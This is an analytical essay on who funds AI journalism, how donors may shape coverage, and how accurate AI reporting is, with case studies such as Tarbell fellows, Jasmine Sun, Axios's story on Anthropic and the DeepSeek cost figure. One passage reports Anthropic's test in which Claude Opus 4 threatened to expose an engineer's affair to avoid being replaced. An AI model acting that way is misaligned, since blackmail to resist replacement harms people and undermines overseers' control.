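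Some nonprofit newsrooms raise money directly. Proof News' *Donors* page lists supporters of its data-driven investigations, including the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, the Omidyar Network and DuckDuckGo, a search company that competes with Google.

### OpenAI's complaint to NBC News

In October 2025 a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported on OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits that had criticised it. One of the nonprofits in the story was the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI and had given money to Tarbell the year before. OpenAI complained privately to NBC, which added a disclosure to the story without announcing the change. Tani (2025) made the dispute public that December in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*. He wrote that OpenAI had objected to the reporting's funding rather than its content. OpenAI declined to comment to him.

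Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, told Tani that fellows and their newsrooms had "total autonomy" and that Tarbell never directed coverage, assignments or angles. He accused OpenAI of trying to discredit the reporting instead of answering its findings. Naina Bajekal, a spokesperson for Coefficient Giving, said the foundation was not involved in coverage decisions. She used to be executive editor of Time, which has hosted four Tarbell fellows.

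People familiar with the arrangements at NBC, Bloomberg and The Verge's parent company told Tani that the publications' own editors supervised the fellows, but none of them would say so on the record. A media executive whose outlet had worked with Tarbell thought OpenAI was "looking for a conspiracy, instead of inward".

Tani was less comfortable. He credited the fellows with real scoops, and noted that some of their stories were positive about AI and others criticised Anthropic as well as OpenAI. But he thought editors should hesitate before accepting reporters paid by an organisation with an ideological view of such an important subject. Semafor had briefly taken on a Tarbell fellow earlier that year and ended the arrangement without publishing any of the fellow's work.

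The conservative Washington Examiner published its criticism around the time Tani began asking questions. It accused technology donors of "paying to insert reporters in major newsrooms" who then amplified the donors' worries. It also pointed out that NBC had taken on its fellow a month before announcing large layoffs. An editor who has just lost staff will find it hard to refuse a free reporter, though the timing doesn't show that the fellow replaced anyone.

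OpenAI was right about the disclosure. NBC should have said from the start that an organisation in the story had helped to fund the reporter, since readers would want to know and it takes one sentence. But the omission did not affect whether the story was true, and OpenAI had publicly defended the subpoenas rather than denying them.

The complaint also concerned the Future of Life Institute, one of Tarbell's smaller donors. The institute has provided less than 1% of the recorded money, so Tarbell could easily do without it. But Tarbell would struggle to replace Coefficient, which is itself connected to an OpenAI competitor through Moskovitz.

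In September 2026, Crozier (2026) criticized that connection in the Examiner article *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*. Crozier uses "allies" loosely to mean donors, some of whom worried about AI before Anthropic existed.

### What an editorial firewall leaves open

Crosson describes two firewalls, one between the donors and Tarbell and one between Tarbell and the newsrooms. If both work, Coefficient can't tell Tarbell to commission a story about OpenAI, and Tarbell can't tell an editor at NBC to run one. The newsroom chooses the story, edits it and can stop it, so a fellow's article does well on three of the four tests of independence. Even with these firewalls, donors can still affect coverage in several ways without anyone giving an instruction.

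Tarbell screens applicants with a written test and interviews before any newsroom meets them. It says it judges them on journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, "not ideological alignment", and I have no reason to doubt that it tries to. But it advertised the 2026 fellowship on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*. Many effective altruists regard advanced AI as a threat to humanity. The advertisement sought people already "thinking deeply about the implications" of the technology. Tarbell advertises elsewhere too, but someone who thinks AI is mostly hype is less likely to apply for a year of training in how to cover it.

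Even a modest difference in who gets hired can change a newsroom's output. Imagine four AI reporters who devote a quarter of their stories to safety. A foundation then pays for a fifth, who devotes three quarters of hers to it and writes as many stories as each of the others. The newsroom's share of safety stories rises from 25% to 35%:

(4 × 0.25 + 0.75) ÷ 5 = 0.35

The new reporter may be excellent, and every story may be accurate and fair, but whether the change is an improvement depends on whether 25% was too low, and an editorial firewall can't resolve that question.

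Funders also choose which subjects to fund. *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026) reports that the new fund's priorities include the conduct of leading AI companies, lobbying, incidents, China, jobs and "AI's transformative potential". The list is sensible and broader than the critics suggest. It doesn't mention copyright or the data workers whose wages Billy Perrigo reported, although a reporter could probably fit either under corporate accountability. Newsrooms that want the money will still tend to propose stories that match the list.

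The hope of renewed support can also discourage recipients from offending their funders. A fellow can stay at her newsroom for another year if Tarbell extends her placement, the newsroom may want another fellow, and Machine Gods may want another $480,000. They all know without being warned that investigating Coefficient Giving would be awkward. But a fellow has a competing reason to impress her editors, who can offer her a permanent job. According to Tarbell's fundraising page, 42% of former fellows had moved into journalism jobs at leading outlets by 2025.

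Tarbell has turned down money on principle at least once. In September 2026 it returned $28,650 raised through the charity platform Manifund, because Manifund had hired Caroline Ellison, who pleaded guilty to fraud in the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Tarbell announced the refund on its Manifund fundraising page, *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*. The refund was about a tenth of one percent of what Tarbell has received since 2022, so it was much easier to make than returning money to Coefficient would be.

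### Three sets of written rules

Many nonprofit newsrooms in the United States follow the standards of the Institute for Nonprofit News (INN), a membership body. Proof News and The Examination, an investigative newsroom that covers health, both reproduce INN's text on editorial independence, and The Examination adds to it in its *Policies*. The table compares these rules with Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics*, as updated in September 2025.

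| | Transformer | INN standard | The Examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donors' power over stories | None over choice, content or framing | No right to review or influence them | No right to assign, review or edit them |
| Gifts for a particular subject | Not mentioned, but it covers only one subject | Allowed | Allowed |
| Donors it names | Coefficient as main funder, with a list of Tarbell's others | Anyone who gives $5,000 or more a year | Anyone who gives $5,000 or more a year |
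| Disclosure with an article | When it covers a funder or interviews a funder's employee | None specified | For money behind a joint project |
| Money it refuses | Payment for coverage; currently also advertising | Left to membership standards | Gifts its board considers a conflict; it also avoids anonymous donors, governments and parties |

All three forbid donors from interfering with a story. None stops a donor from choosing a subject, and two explicitly permit it. A ban would be impractical because few foundations give money without a purpose in mind.

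Transformer is unusually open about its outlook. It says in its rules that there is a "non-negligible chance" that AI will soon reshape society, that the technology may pose serious risks, and that the publication covers AI "through that lens". Readers who disagree at least know its writers' assumptions. Transformer also promises to put criticism to its subjects before publication, and forbids staff to own shares in individual companies it covers.

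Transformer's reporters may not own Anthropic shares, but when they write about Anthropic, the rules don't require them to disclose that a donor has invested in it. The rules require disclosure only when a reporter covers the donor itself or interviews someone who works there. An article comparing the safety records of Anthropic and OpenAI could therefore omit Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic without breaking the rules.

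Transformer also publishes opinion, which makes its funding more contentious. On 9 November 2026 its editor called on Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, to resign. Huang resigned three days later, and Nvidia's board reappointed him on 23 November, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic投资人被曝资助《纽约时报》专栏作者，关联媒体曾要求黄仁勋辞职* (2026). This timing doesn't show that the article caused the resignation. An editorial firewall can't make such an article neutral, because its purpose is to argue for a position.

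### Jasmine Sun and Anthropic's shares

A dispute over the gap in disclosure of donors' investments began later that month. On 17 November the New York Times announced that Jasmine Sun would write its weekly AI newsletter and contribute to its opinion section. The next day Anthropic priced its initial public offering at $83 a share, and the Times published an article in which Sun described what Anthropic's employees believed about AI safety and asked whether the company could keep to its mission once it had public shareholders.

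Earlier in 2026, Sun had received $50,000 through an Omidyar Network programme for reporters. The network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, had bought $1.5 million of Anthropic shares from the bankrupt FTX in March 2024. The shares were worth more than $55 million when trading opened. The article disclosed none of this, according to 凤凰网, which relied on a story by the American site ZeroHedge.

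Critics also mentioned money that Sun had received from Tarbell. Crosson replied that Tarbell had paid for a different article, an August story on data centres, which disclosed the grant. The Omidyar Network said its reporters had full editorial autonomy. 凤凰网 found no direct evidence that a funder had interfered with what Sun wrote.

Sun discloses the Omidyar Network's funding on her website and says that she works without outside editorial oversight. But few Times readers will look up an author's site, so the Times should have added a one-sentence disclosure, especially on the day that investors were deciding what Anthropic was worth. The size of the shareholding doesn't show whether any influence would favor Anthropic, since an article that questioned whether the company could keep its promises might have lowered the price.

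Casey Newton's show, Machine Gods, has a similar problem. It now takes money from Tarbell, whose two largest donors have investment ties to Anthropic. Newton already discloses that his partner works at Anthropic, and he should mention both connections when he covers the company.

### Funders who want faster AI development

OpenAI has doubled its support for the Lenfest Institute's newsroom fellowships. It is adding $10 million, half in cash and half in credit for its products, and is the only funder of this round, as Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*. The added support equals Tarbell's entire new fund. The Lenfest fellows mostly help local newsrooms use AI, so they have fewer chances than Tarbell's fellows to write about AI companies.

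The same gaps remain. OpenAI has chosen to fund newsrooms' use of AI over reporting on AI's effects, and the second $10 million gives newsrooms good reason to hope for renewal. The conflict is also more direct than at Tarbell, because the donor is one of the companies reporters need to investigate. If a newspaper with a Lenfest fellow covers OpenAI, it should disclose the money for the same reason NBC had to.

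Sun has also received support from Emergent Ventures, a grant programme run by the economist Tyler Cowen, who has argued against slowing AI down. Her funders therefore include people on different sides of the debate, which makes any one of them less likely to control her work. She would still have to disclose each of them where relevant.

Build American AI's campaign offered influencers money for a particular message, which an editorial firewall forbids. Its director, Nathan Leamer, has criticised donors on the other side, telling the New York Post that there was a "huge ecosystem pushing AI doomerism". The Post article also quoted a report that put spending by a network of donors around Coefficient at $5.9 billion. The Pixel Envy blog post *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* called the article deceptive. Coefficient gives heavily to other causes, such as global health, so its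 total spending is a poor guide to what it spends on AI, let alone on journalism.

### Evidence that donors shape coverage

Nobody seems to have published a message in which a Tarbell donor asked for a story or had one stopped, or a fellow's account of such a request. Either would be the clearest evidence of donor influence. Roose told Semafor that Tarbell had not interfered when Newton worked with it at Platformer, but Roose was about to benefit from a large grant.

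The Washington Examiner instead reviewed the articles that fellows wrote in 2025. It found that safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics, and took this as a sign of the donors' influence. But it published no counts and didn't compare the fellows with other AI reporters, who also write a lot about regulation. Several of the topics it listed, such as students cheating and the energy use of data centres, have little to do with the fear that AI will destroy humanity. The Examiner also observed that negative headlines attract more readers, which would give any newsroom a reason to publish negative stories even without a donor.

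Its other example was The Argument, a centre-left publication that received $1 million from Open Philanthropy in June 2025 and later published several articles critical of AI companies. The grant was for journalism about abundance, progress and economic growth. The writers may have held their critical opinions anyway, and the donor may have chosen the publication because it liked the writers.

Research on other subjects suggests that foundations influence journalism indirectly. In *Foundation Funding and the Boundaries of Journalism* (2019), Martin Scott, Mel Bunce and Kate Wright studied nonprofit newsrooms that covered international news. They found that foundations didn't try to dictate what reporters wrote, but their money encouraged longer stories on a few specialised themes and gave journalists extra work besides reporting and editing. If the same is true of AI reporting, donors will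 have affected the choice of subjects more than the conclusions of articles.

Some people in AI safety openly value Tarbell's work for its usefulness to their cause. Manifund's database lists several gifts to Tarbell under "Advocacy" and Tallinn's latest, of $807,000, under "Training pipelines". Those are the database's labels, not Tarbell's, and reporters don't necessarily do what a donor hopes. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, recommended a $10,000 gift, saying that fellows who had interviewed him asked critical questions and made fewer factual errors than most journalists. He added that he didn't mean they shared his opinions. His praise is evidence of the fellows' competence, though he is a donor and a source whom they may have treated well.

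A researcher could do better by comparing fellows with other AI reporters at the same newsrooms in the same months. She would count how often each group wrote about catastrophic risks, Anthropic, OpenAI and the donors, and have readers judge how critical the articles were without knowing who wrote them. If fellows were as critical of Anthropic as their colleagues were, the donors' investments would look less important. If the two groups covered different topics, that alone wouldn't show why, because Tarbell may choose people who already cared about those topics.

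A researcher could separate the effect of the Tarbell fellowship from the choice of fellows by comparing the later work of applicants who narrowly got a place with that of applicants who narrowly missed one. She would need several years of applications because there are only 16 places a year. Tarbell already grades the applicants' written tests, and it could release the scores and the applicants' later articles to researchers with the names removed.

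## How accurate the reporting is and what it changes

Nobody seems to have compared Tarbell's fellows with their colleagues, but several researchers have studied AI news as a whole. They usually do a content analysis, collecting articles from chosen outlets over a set period and recording each one's topic, sources and tone. This shows whom reporters rely on, but not whether their articles are accurate.

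### Whom reporters quote

A 2018 study of eight months of British news found that most articles about AI followed industry announcements. The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* summarises the study and criticises journalists for often amplifying "self-interested assertions" about what AI could do. The institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* mentions researchers in Canada who found much the same. But the British study predates ChatGPT by four years, and newer studies have more mixed findings.

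The highest recent figure for industry sources is for the *New York Times*. In *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, Hanna Barakat (2024) analysed a sample of the newspaper's AI articles from January to March 2024 and found that 67% of the people quoted worked in the commercial technology industry. Of the people mentioned, 61% worked in the industry and only 3.5% came from civil society organisations. Barakat also noticed that the newspaper called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert", but called people who worked for technology companies simply experts.

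Barakat works for a firm that campaigns on the power of technology companies, and she studied one newspaper for three months. Counting quotations also can't distinguish promotion from criticism. The *New Yorker*'s investigation of Sam Altman would appear to rely very heavily on industry sources, because nearly everyone who had seen the events worked in the industry.

*Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?*, by Lüders, Promies and colleagues, found a better balance in Germany. The researchers used software and human coders to identify the speakers in ten newspapers' articles about text-generating AI from November 2022 to April 2024. Scientists and businesspeople appeared about equally often, but the experts more often knew how to build AI products than how to explain and test the underlying technology. As a result, readers got few independent assessments of whether the technology worked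 as promised.

Studies of tone suggest that large newspapers have become fairly sceptical of AI. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of AI coverage in the *New York Times*, the Dutch *Volkskrant* and Brazil's *Folha de S.Paulo* between June 2020 and September 2023 that found the coverage more critical than researchers had assumed. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) found that three leading American dailies took a cautious tone and wrote more about everyday uses and present effects than about speculative futures. The tone was more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own AI tools. This fits the worry that reporters who talk only to a company repeat its message, but reporters may also look for critics mainly when they already doubt a claim.

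Specialist sites seem to do worse. *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (2024) found that a large share of Brazilian coverage echoed companies' announcements, and that product news was even more dominant in the two technology outlets studied. Earlier research on five Brazilian technology sites found that each averaged about 50 articles a day. At that pace, reporters have little time to do more than rewrite press releases.

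None of these studies counts investigations. Researchers record an article's topic and who speaks in it, but not whether the reporter uncovered something a company wanted to keep private. A rough calculation suggests that investigations are a small share of the coverage. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* draws on 18,032 articles published by 15 outlets between 2022 and 2024, or about 400 per outlet per year. If each outlet had published ten investigations of AI companies a year, which is surely more than most did, they would have made up about 2.5% of these articles.

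### Errors and corrections

Researchers have measured the accuracy of ordinary news by sending articles to the people named in them. Scott Maier of the University of Oregon did this with 14 American newspapers in a 2005 study, and the sources found errors in 61% of local news and feature stories. In a later study of 1,220 articles with factual errors, Maier found that newspapers had corrected only about 2% of them, so a newspaper with few corrections isn't necessarily accurate. Many of the errors were minor, and the people in a story aren't neutral judges of it. No one seems to have done such a study of reporting on AI companies, so the evidence there consists of individual cases.

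Some errors come from misreading technical results. In its paper on the V3 model, from December 2024, DeepSeek estimated the cost of the final training run by multiplying the hours that its chips had worked by an assumed rental price:

2.788 million hours × $2 = $5.576 million

The "DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report" put the cost of training the model at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Many news reports in January 2025 nevertheless said that DeepSeek's AI had cost about $6 million to build, and compared that figure with American companies' total spending. In this case the company's document was more accurate than much of the reporting on it. On 27 January Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value. Investors had other reasons to worry, including the quality of DeepSeek's models, so the misreading doesn't explain the whole fall.

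An accurate number can also mislead when it is reported without context. In May 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 described a test in which the model, playing an assistant at a fictional company, read emails showing that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. In one version of the test, Claude threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of trials. That figure applies only to this contrived situation, in which the testers had deliberately left the model few options besides blackmail and accepting its replacement. Many headlines didn't mention that the engineer was invented, so readers could easily conclude that Claude had threatened someone at Anthropic.

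Writers can add to this kind of confusion by describing a model as if it had a human mind. The study of 18,032 articles found that such descriptions were present but not dominant, and varied more between outlets than between regions.

People can come to treat a report from anonymous sources as fact as others repeat it. On 22 November 2023, five days after OpenAI's board fired Altman, Reuters reported that several researchers had written to the board beforehand about a powerful discovery connected with a project called Q*. It cited two unnamed people, who said the letter was one of several grievances that led to the firing. Reuters said it had been unable to see the letter. The Verge then cited its own source, who said that the board had never received such a letter and that research progress had played no part in the decision to fire Altman.

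Many later articles and videos treated the letter as the likely explanation anyway. The project was real, but in March 2024 OpenAI announced that a law firm's review had found that concerns about product safety or the pace of development did not cause the firing. OpenAI commissioned the review and published only a summary, so it isn't independent proof. But Helen Toner, one of the directors who fired Altman, also gave other reasons, and she had no motive to protect him. Reuters may have accurately described what its sources believed, and its story was more careful than most retellings.

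Karen Hao acknowledged and corrected an error in *Empire of AI* after the blogger Andy Masley pointed out in late 2025 that one of its water comparisons was implausible. The book had said that a data centre Google proposed near Santiago, Chile, could need more than a thousand times as much water as the 88,000 residents of the surrounding municipality. The figure for the residents' use was in cubic metres, but the comparison had treated it as litres, which made their use look 1,000 times smaller than it was. The data centre's maximum was roughly equal to the residents' use, and Masley argued that its normal use would have been far lower.

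Few of her roughly 260 interviewees would have known how much water a Chilean suburb uses, so interviewing them could not have prevented this error. A reader could find it by checking the arithmetic because she had published the comparison. The correction does not affect her reporting on OpenAI, which rests on other evidence, but it does weaken one of the book's most striking examples of how data centres harm the people who live near them.

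Companies make similar mistakes. When OpenAI presented GPT-5 in August 2025, one chart showed a taller bar for a score of 52.8% than for one of 69.1%. Another put the new model's rate of deception in a coding test at 50% instead of 16.5%. Altman called it a "mega chart screwup", and OpenAI's written announcement had the correct charts. The second error made OpenAI look worse than it was, which suggests carelessness more than deceit. Journalists' errors deserve the same benefit of the doubt unless they consistently favour one side.

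### Why bad news is overrepresented

Even if every article were accurate, the selection of stories could still mislead. Reporters write about a chatbot that gives a teenager dangerous advice, not about the thousands of conversations in which it doesn't. Suppose 20 reporters each test a chatbot that is no worse than its competitors, and each test has a 5% chance of making it look worse through bad luck. The chance that at least one reporter gets such a result is:

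1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

If 20 reporters test a chatbot and one gets an alarming result, that reporter has a story, and the other 19 will probably write about something else. Readers see the alarming test and don't know about the others. Newsrooms could reduce the problem by mentioning uneventful results too, at least in a sentence, but few people would read a whole article about a chatbot behaving well.

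*The Many Morals of AI* (2026) found that North American news about AI dwells on warnings more than news elsewhere does. Much of the difference disappears once the researchers account for how negative the articles are, and North American journalism is also more negative when AI isn't the main subject. Coverage of an AI company can therefore be negative without reporters having singled the company out.

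Companies announce their own successes, so bad news may be what readers most need from reporters. Selecting for bad news is mainly a problem when someone draws conclusions from the number of stories.

### Axios and Anthropic on handing decisions to AI

On 25 November 2026, a week after Anthropic priced its shares for sale to the public, Axios published a story that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected within hours. The story, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), reported that executives at other companies were resisting a "common view inside Anthropic". Mills's unnamed sources said this view was that humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people. Some employees had come to agree that people would hand over authority safely and in many cases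 should.

Madison Mills also collected public remarks by Amodei. In a February 2026 interview with the *New York Times*, he said of life-critical decisions that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In November 2024, he predicted that AI systems would lead scientific research and give orders to humans. In an essay from the same year, he described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources to people, using judgments that could derive from human values.

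Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trained Claude not to undermine human oversight. In a long post on X, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that handing governance to AI would be "a terrible idea", but that he had a "mixed" view of letting it complete tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). He added that nobody who had carefully read his writing or interviews could reasonably reach Axios's conclusion, according to *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), Ya Libnan's repost of Axios's follow-up.

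Axios stood by the story. An Axios spokesperson told Newsweek that it "speaks for itself" and had covered Anthropic's response at length (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). "At length" is an overstatement, because the original story gave Anthropic's response one sentence. But Axios reported Amodei's objection the same day in a second story (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*).

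The two sides were partly arguing about different claims. The original story's first sentence mentioned "some decision-making power", while its headline mentioned "surrendering human free will". Critics quoted in the story connected the two by warning of a slippery slope. Amodei denied the headline's version, which his remarks don't support, but he did not deny the milder one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that his post didn't address his earlier remarks.

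Readers can check the February remark in the unofficial transcript on sozai.app, *Anthropic’s CEO*. The interviewer suggests that law and custom might keep human judges in place even when AI could replace them. Amodei answers that people will want to stay in charge in many cases, including some where they make worse decisions, but he makes an exception for life-critical and safety-critical cases. Mills quoted both parts of this answer, so she did not take the exception out of context.

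Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is also less clear than his post suggests. An AI system that decides which patient gets the last intensive care bed is completing a task for the hospital, but also exercising power over the patients. The economy in his essay, which he offered as a possibility rather than a plan, raises the same difficulty, because whoever distributes a society's resources is governing it to some extent.

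| Claim | What a reader can establish |
|---|---|
| Amodei has said AI should take over some life-critical decisions | True, from the interview |
| Amodei wants AI to govern people | He denies it, and the remarks Axios cited don't show it |
| Some Anthropic employees favour handing over authority | Plausible, but it depends on Mills's unnamed sources |
| The view is common inside Anthropic | Unknown |

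The last claim matters most for the company's reputation and has the weakest published support. Forty people in a company of 4,000 would justify "some employees" but hardly "a common view". Mills did not say how many people she had spoken to, whether they worked at Anthropic, or whether they held the view themselves or were describing colleagues. She could have given the number without exposing anyone. According to Castro, Axios had attributed a story on unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI to more than two dozen sources a day earlier.

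One named source, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did call the view "extraordinarily common", but he was describing AI safety circles in general. OpenAI competes with Anthropic and has agreed to help fund local Axios newsrooms. Readers should know about this connection, although nothing suggests that it influenced the story. Amodei had an interest too, since he had new shareholders to reassure and Anthropic's shares fell below their first-day price that Wednesday.

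An anonymous survey of Anthropic's staff could largely settle how common the view is, if the questions distinguished letting AI drive a car from letting it run a country. Only Anthropic could easily conduct one, but outsiders would want someone else to write the questions.

### Studies of other industries

Researchers have better evidence about the effects of reporting in industries that have more companies and clearer rules than AI does. It is hard to separate the effect of a story from whatever prompted it, because journalists may cover scandals that a company would have had to fix anyway.

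Alexander Dyck, Natalya Volchkova and Luigi Zingales addressed this problem in *The Corporate Governance Role of the Media* (2008). They studied 98 cases between 1999 and 2002 in which Russian companies had abused their shareholders, for example by issuing new shares cheaply to insiders. The investment fund Hermitage lobbied foreign journalists to write about abuses at companies whose shares it owned. Those companies therefore got more coverage in the British and American press, partly for a reason unrelated to how easy the abuses were to reverse.

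The economists used the fund's holdings at the start of the period to predict coverage, and found that companies with more predicted coverage were more likely to reverse abuses. Each extra article in the Anglo-American press raised the chance of a reversal by about five percentage points. The method would fail if Hermitage's ownership also helped reverse abuses in other ways, such as through lawsuits. The coverage seems to have worked partly by damaging the companies' reputations abroad and partly by forcing Russian regulators to act.

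Both mechanisms could affect AI companies. Anthropic and Meta have public shareholders, and OpenAI depends on investors and large customers. Attorneys general quickly took up Reuters' findings about Meta's chatbots. But Russian companies that needed foreign money had strong reason to care what the *Financial Times* printed, while a leading AI company can often find another investor. It is also easier to tell whether a company has cancelled a share issue than whether it has made a model safer.

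In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Adair Morse and Zingales examined who uncovered 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees uncovered 17%, the media 13%, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. The media's share rose to 24% when the researchers gave more weight to larger frauds, which bring a reporter more recognition.

These percentages describe only the frauds that somebody discovered, so they don't show how many the press missed. They suggest that journalists find things official watchdogs overlook. AI companies have fewer official watchdogs than listed companies had in 2000, which may make reporters more important. But AI companies also have more secrets that an outsider can't understand without help. It is easier for a reporter to learn to read a balance sheet than to judge whether a safety test was sound.

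The study also suggests that rewards encourage employees to expose fraud. American law can give someone who exposes fraud against the government a share of the money recovered. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills, employees uncovered 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Safety researchers at AI companies usually can't expect such a reward, because the dangers that worry them seldom involve stolen public money.

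In *When the Local Newspaper Leaves Town* (2022), Jonas Heese, Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos and Caspar Peter compared public companies' facilities before and after a local newspaper closed, and also compared them with facilities in places that kept their newspapers. After a closure, violations of federal rules rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15%. The larger rise in penalties suggests that violations increased more in severity than in number. The researchers found that local economic conditions did not explain the result, although a failing economy could both close a newspaper and tempt companies to cut corners.

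This study applies best to the parts of the AI industry that a local reporter can investigate, such as data centres, with their noise, water use and generators. It applies less to research offices in San Francisco, because dozens of newsrooms cover OpenAI and the closure of one would hardly reduce the scrutiny the company receives.

### Did the story cause the change?

Most claims about the influence of AI reporting rest on timing. A newsroom publishes a story, the company changes a policy, and the newsroom reports that the story led to the change. But a company that announces a new safety measure every month will announce one within a month of any story. A company may also have already planned the change, or made it because of a lawsuit that also prompted the story.

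When a company changes a policy soon after a story, the timing is stronger evidence of the press's influence if the change is specific and the old policy had lasted for years. OpenAI's reversal on exit agreements, within a week of Vox's first story, is strong evidence for that reason. The evidence is less clear for Meta's removal of its rule allowing romantic chats with children, because Reuters has given two accounts of what prompted it, but the reporting played a part in both.

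Internal documents would provide better evidence. If a company had drafted the new policy before the reporter first called, the story could at most have sped up the announcement. An email urging colleagues to fix a problem before publication would suggest that the reporting prompted the fix. Lawsuits sometimes make such messages public.

Researchers can also compare companies that reporters have exposed with those they haven't, but there are so few leading AI companies that this could detect only a very large effect. Suppose ten AI companies use the same restrictive contract and reporters expose four of them. Within a year, three of the four exposed companies (75%) drop the contract, and so do three of the other six (50%). If the stories had made no difference, a gap at least this large in favour of the exposed companies would still occur by chance about 45% of the time.

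The comparison is also misleading if a story affects companies it doesn't name. Anthropic began removing non-disparagement terms from its own agreements in June 2024, weeks after Vox's stories about OpenAI. If the stories influenced Anthropic, a researcher who treated it as the unaffected company in the comparison would underestimate their effect.

Matthew Johnson measured this kind of spillover in *Regulation by Shaming* (2020). In 2009 the American workplace safety agency began issuing press releases about employers whose fines exceeded a cutoff. Employers just above and just below the cutoff had committed similar violations, so the press release was the main difference between them. Johnson found that after a press release, nearby workplaces in the same industry complied better with safety rules and had fewer injuries. The agency would have needed 210 additional inspections to match the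 improvement from one press release.

Newsrooms don't choose stories by a numerical cutoff, so nobody can copy Johnson's design exactly. But other important news sometimes pushes a story off the front page for reasons unrelated to the company. A researcher could collect investigations of AI companies from many countries and test whether those published on quiet days led to more changes than those published during an election or a war. She would have to decide in advance what counted as a change, and include the investigations that no change followed.
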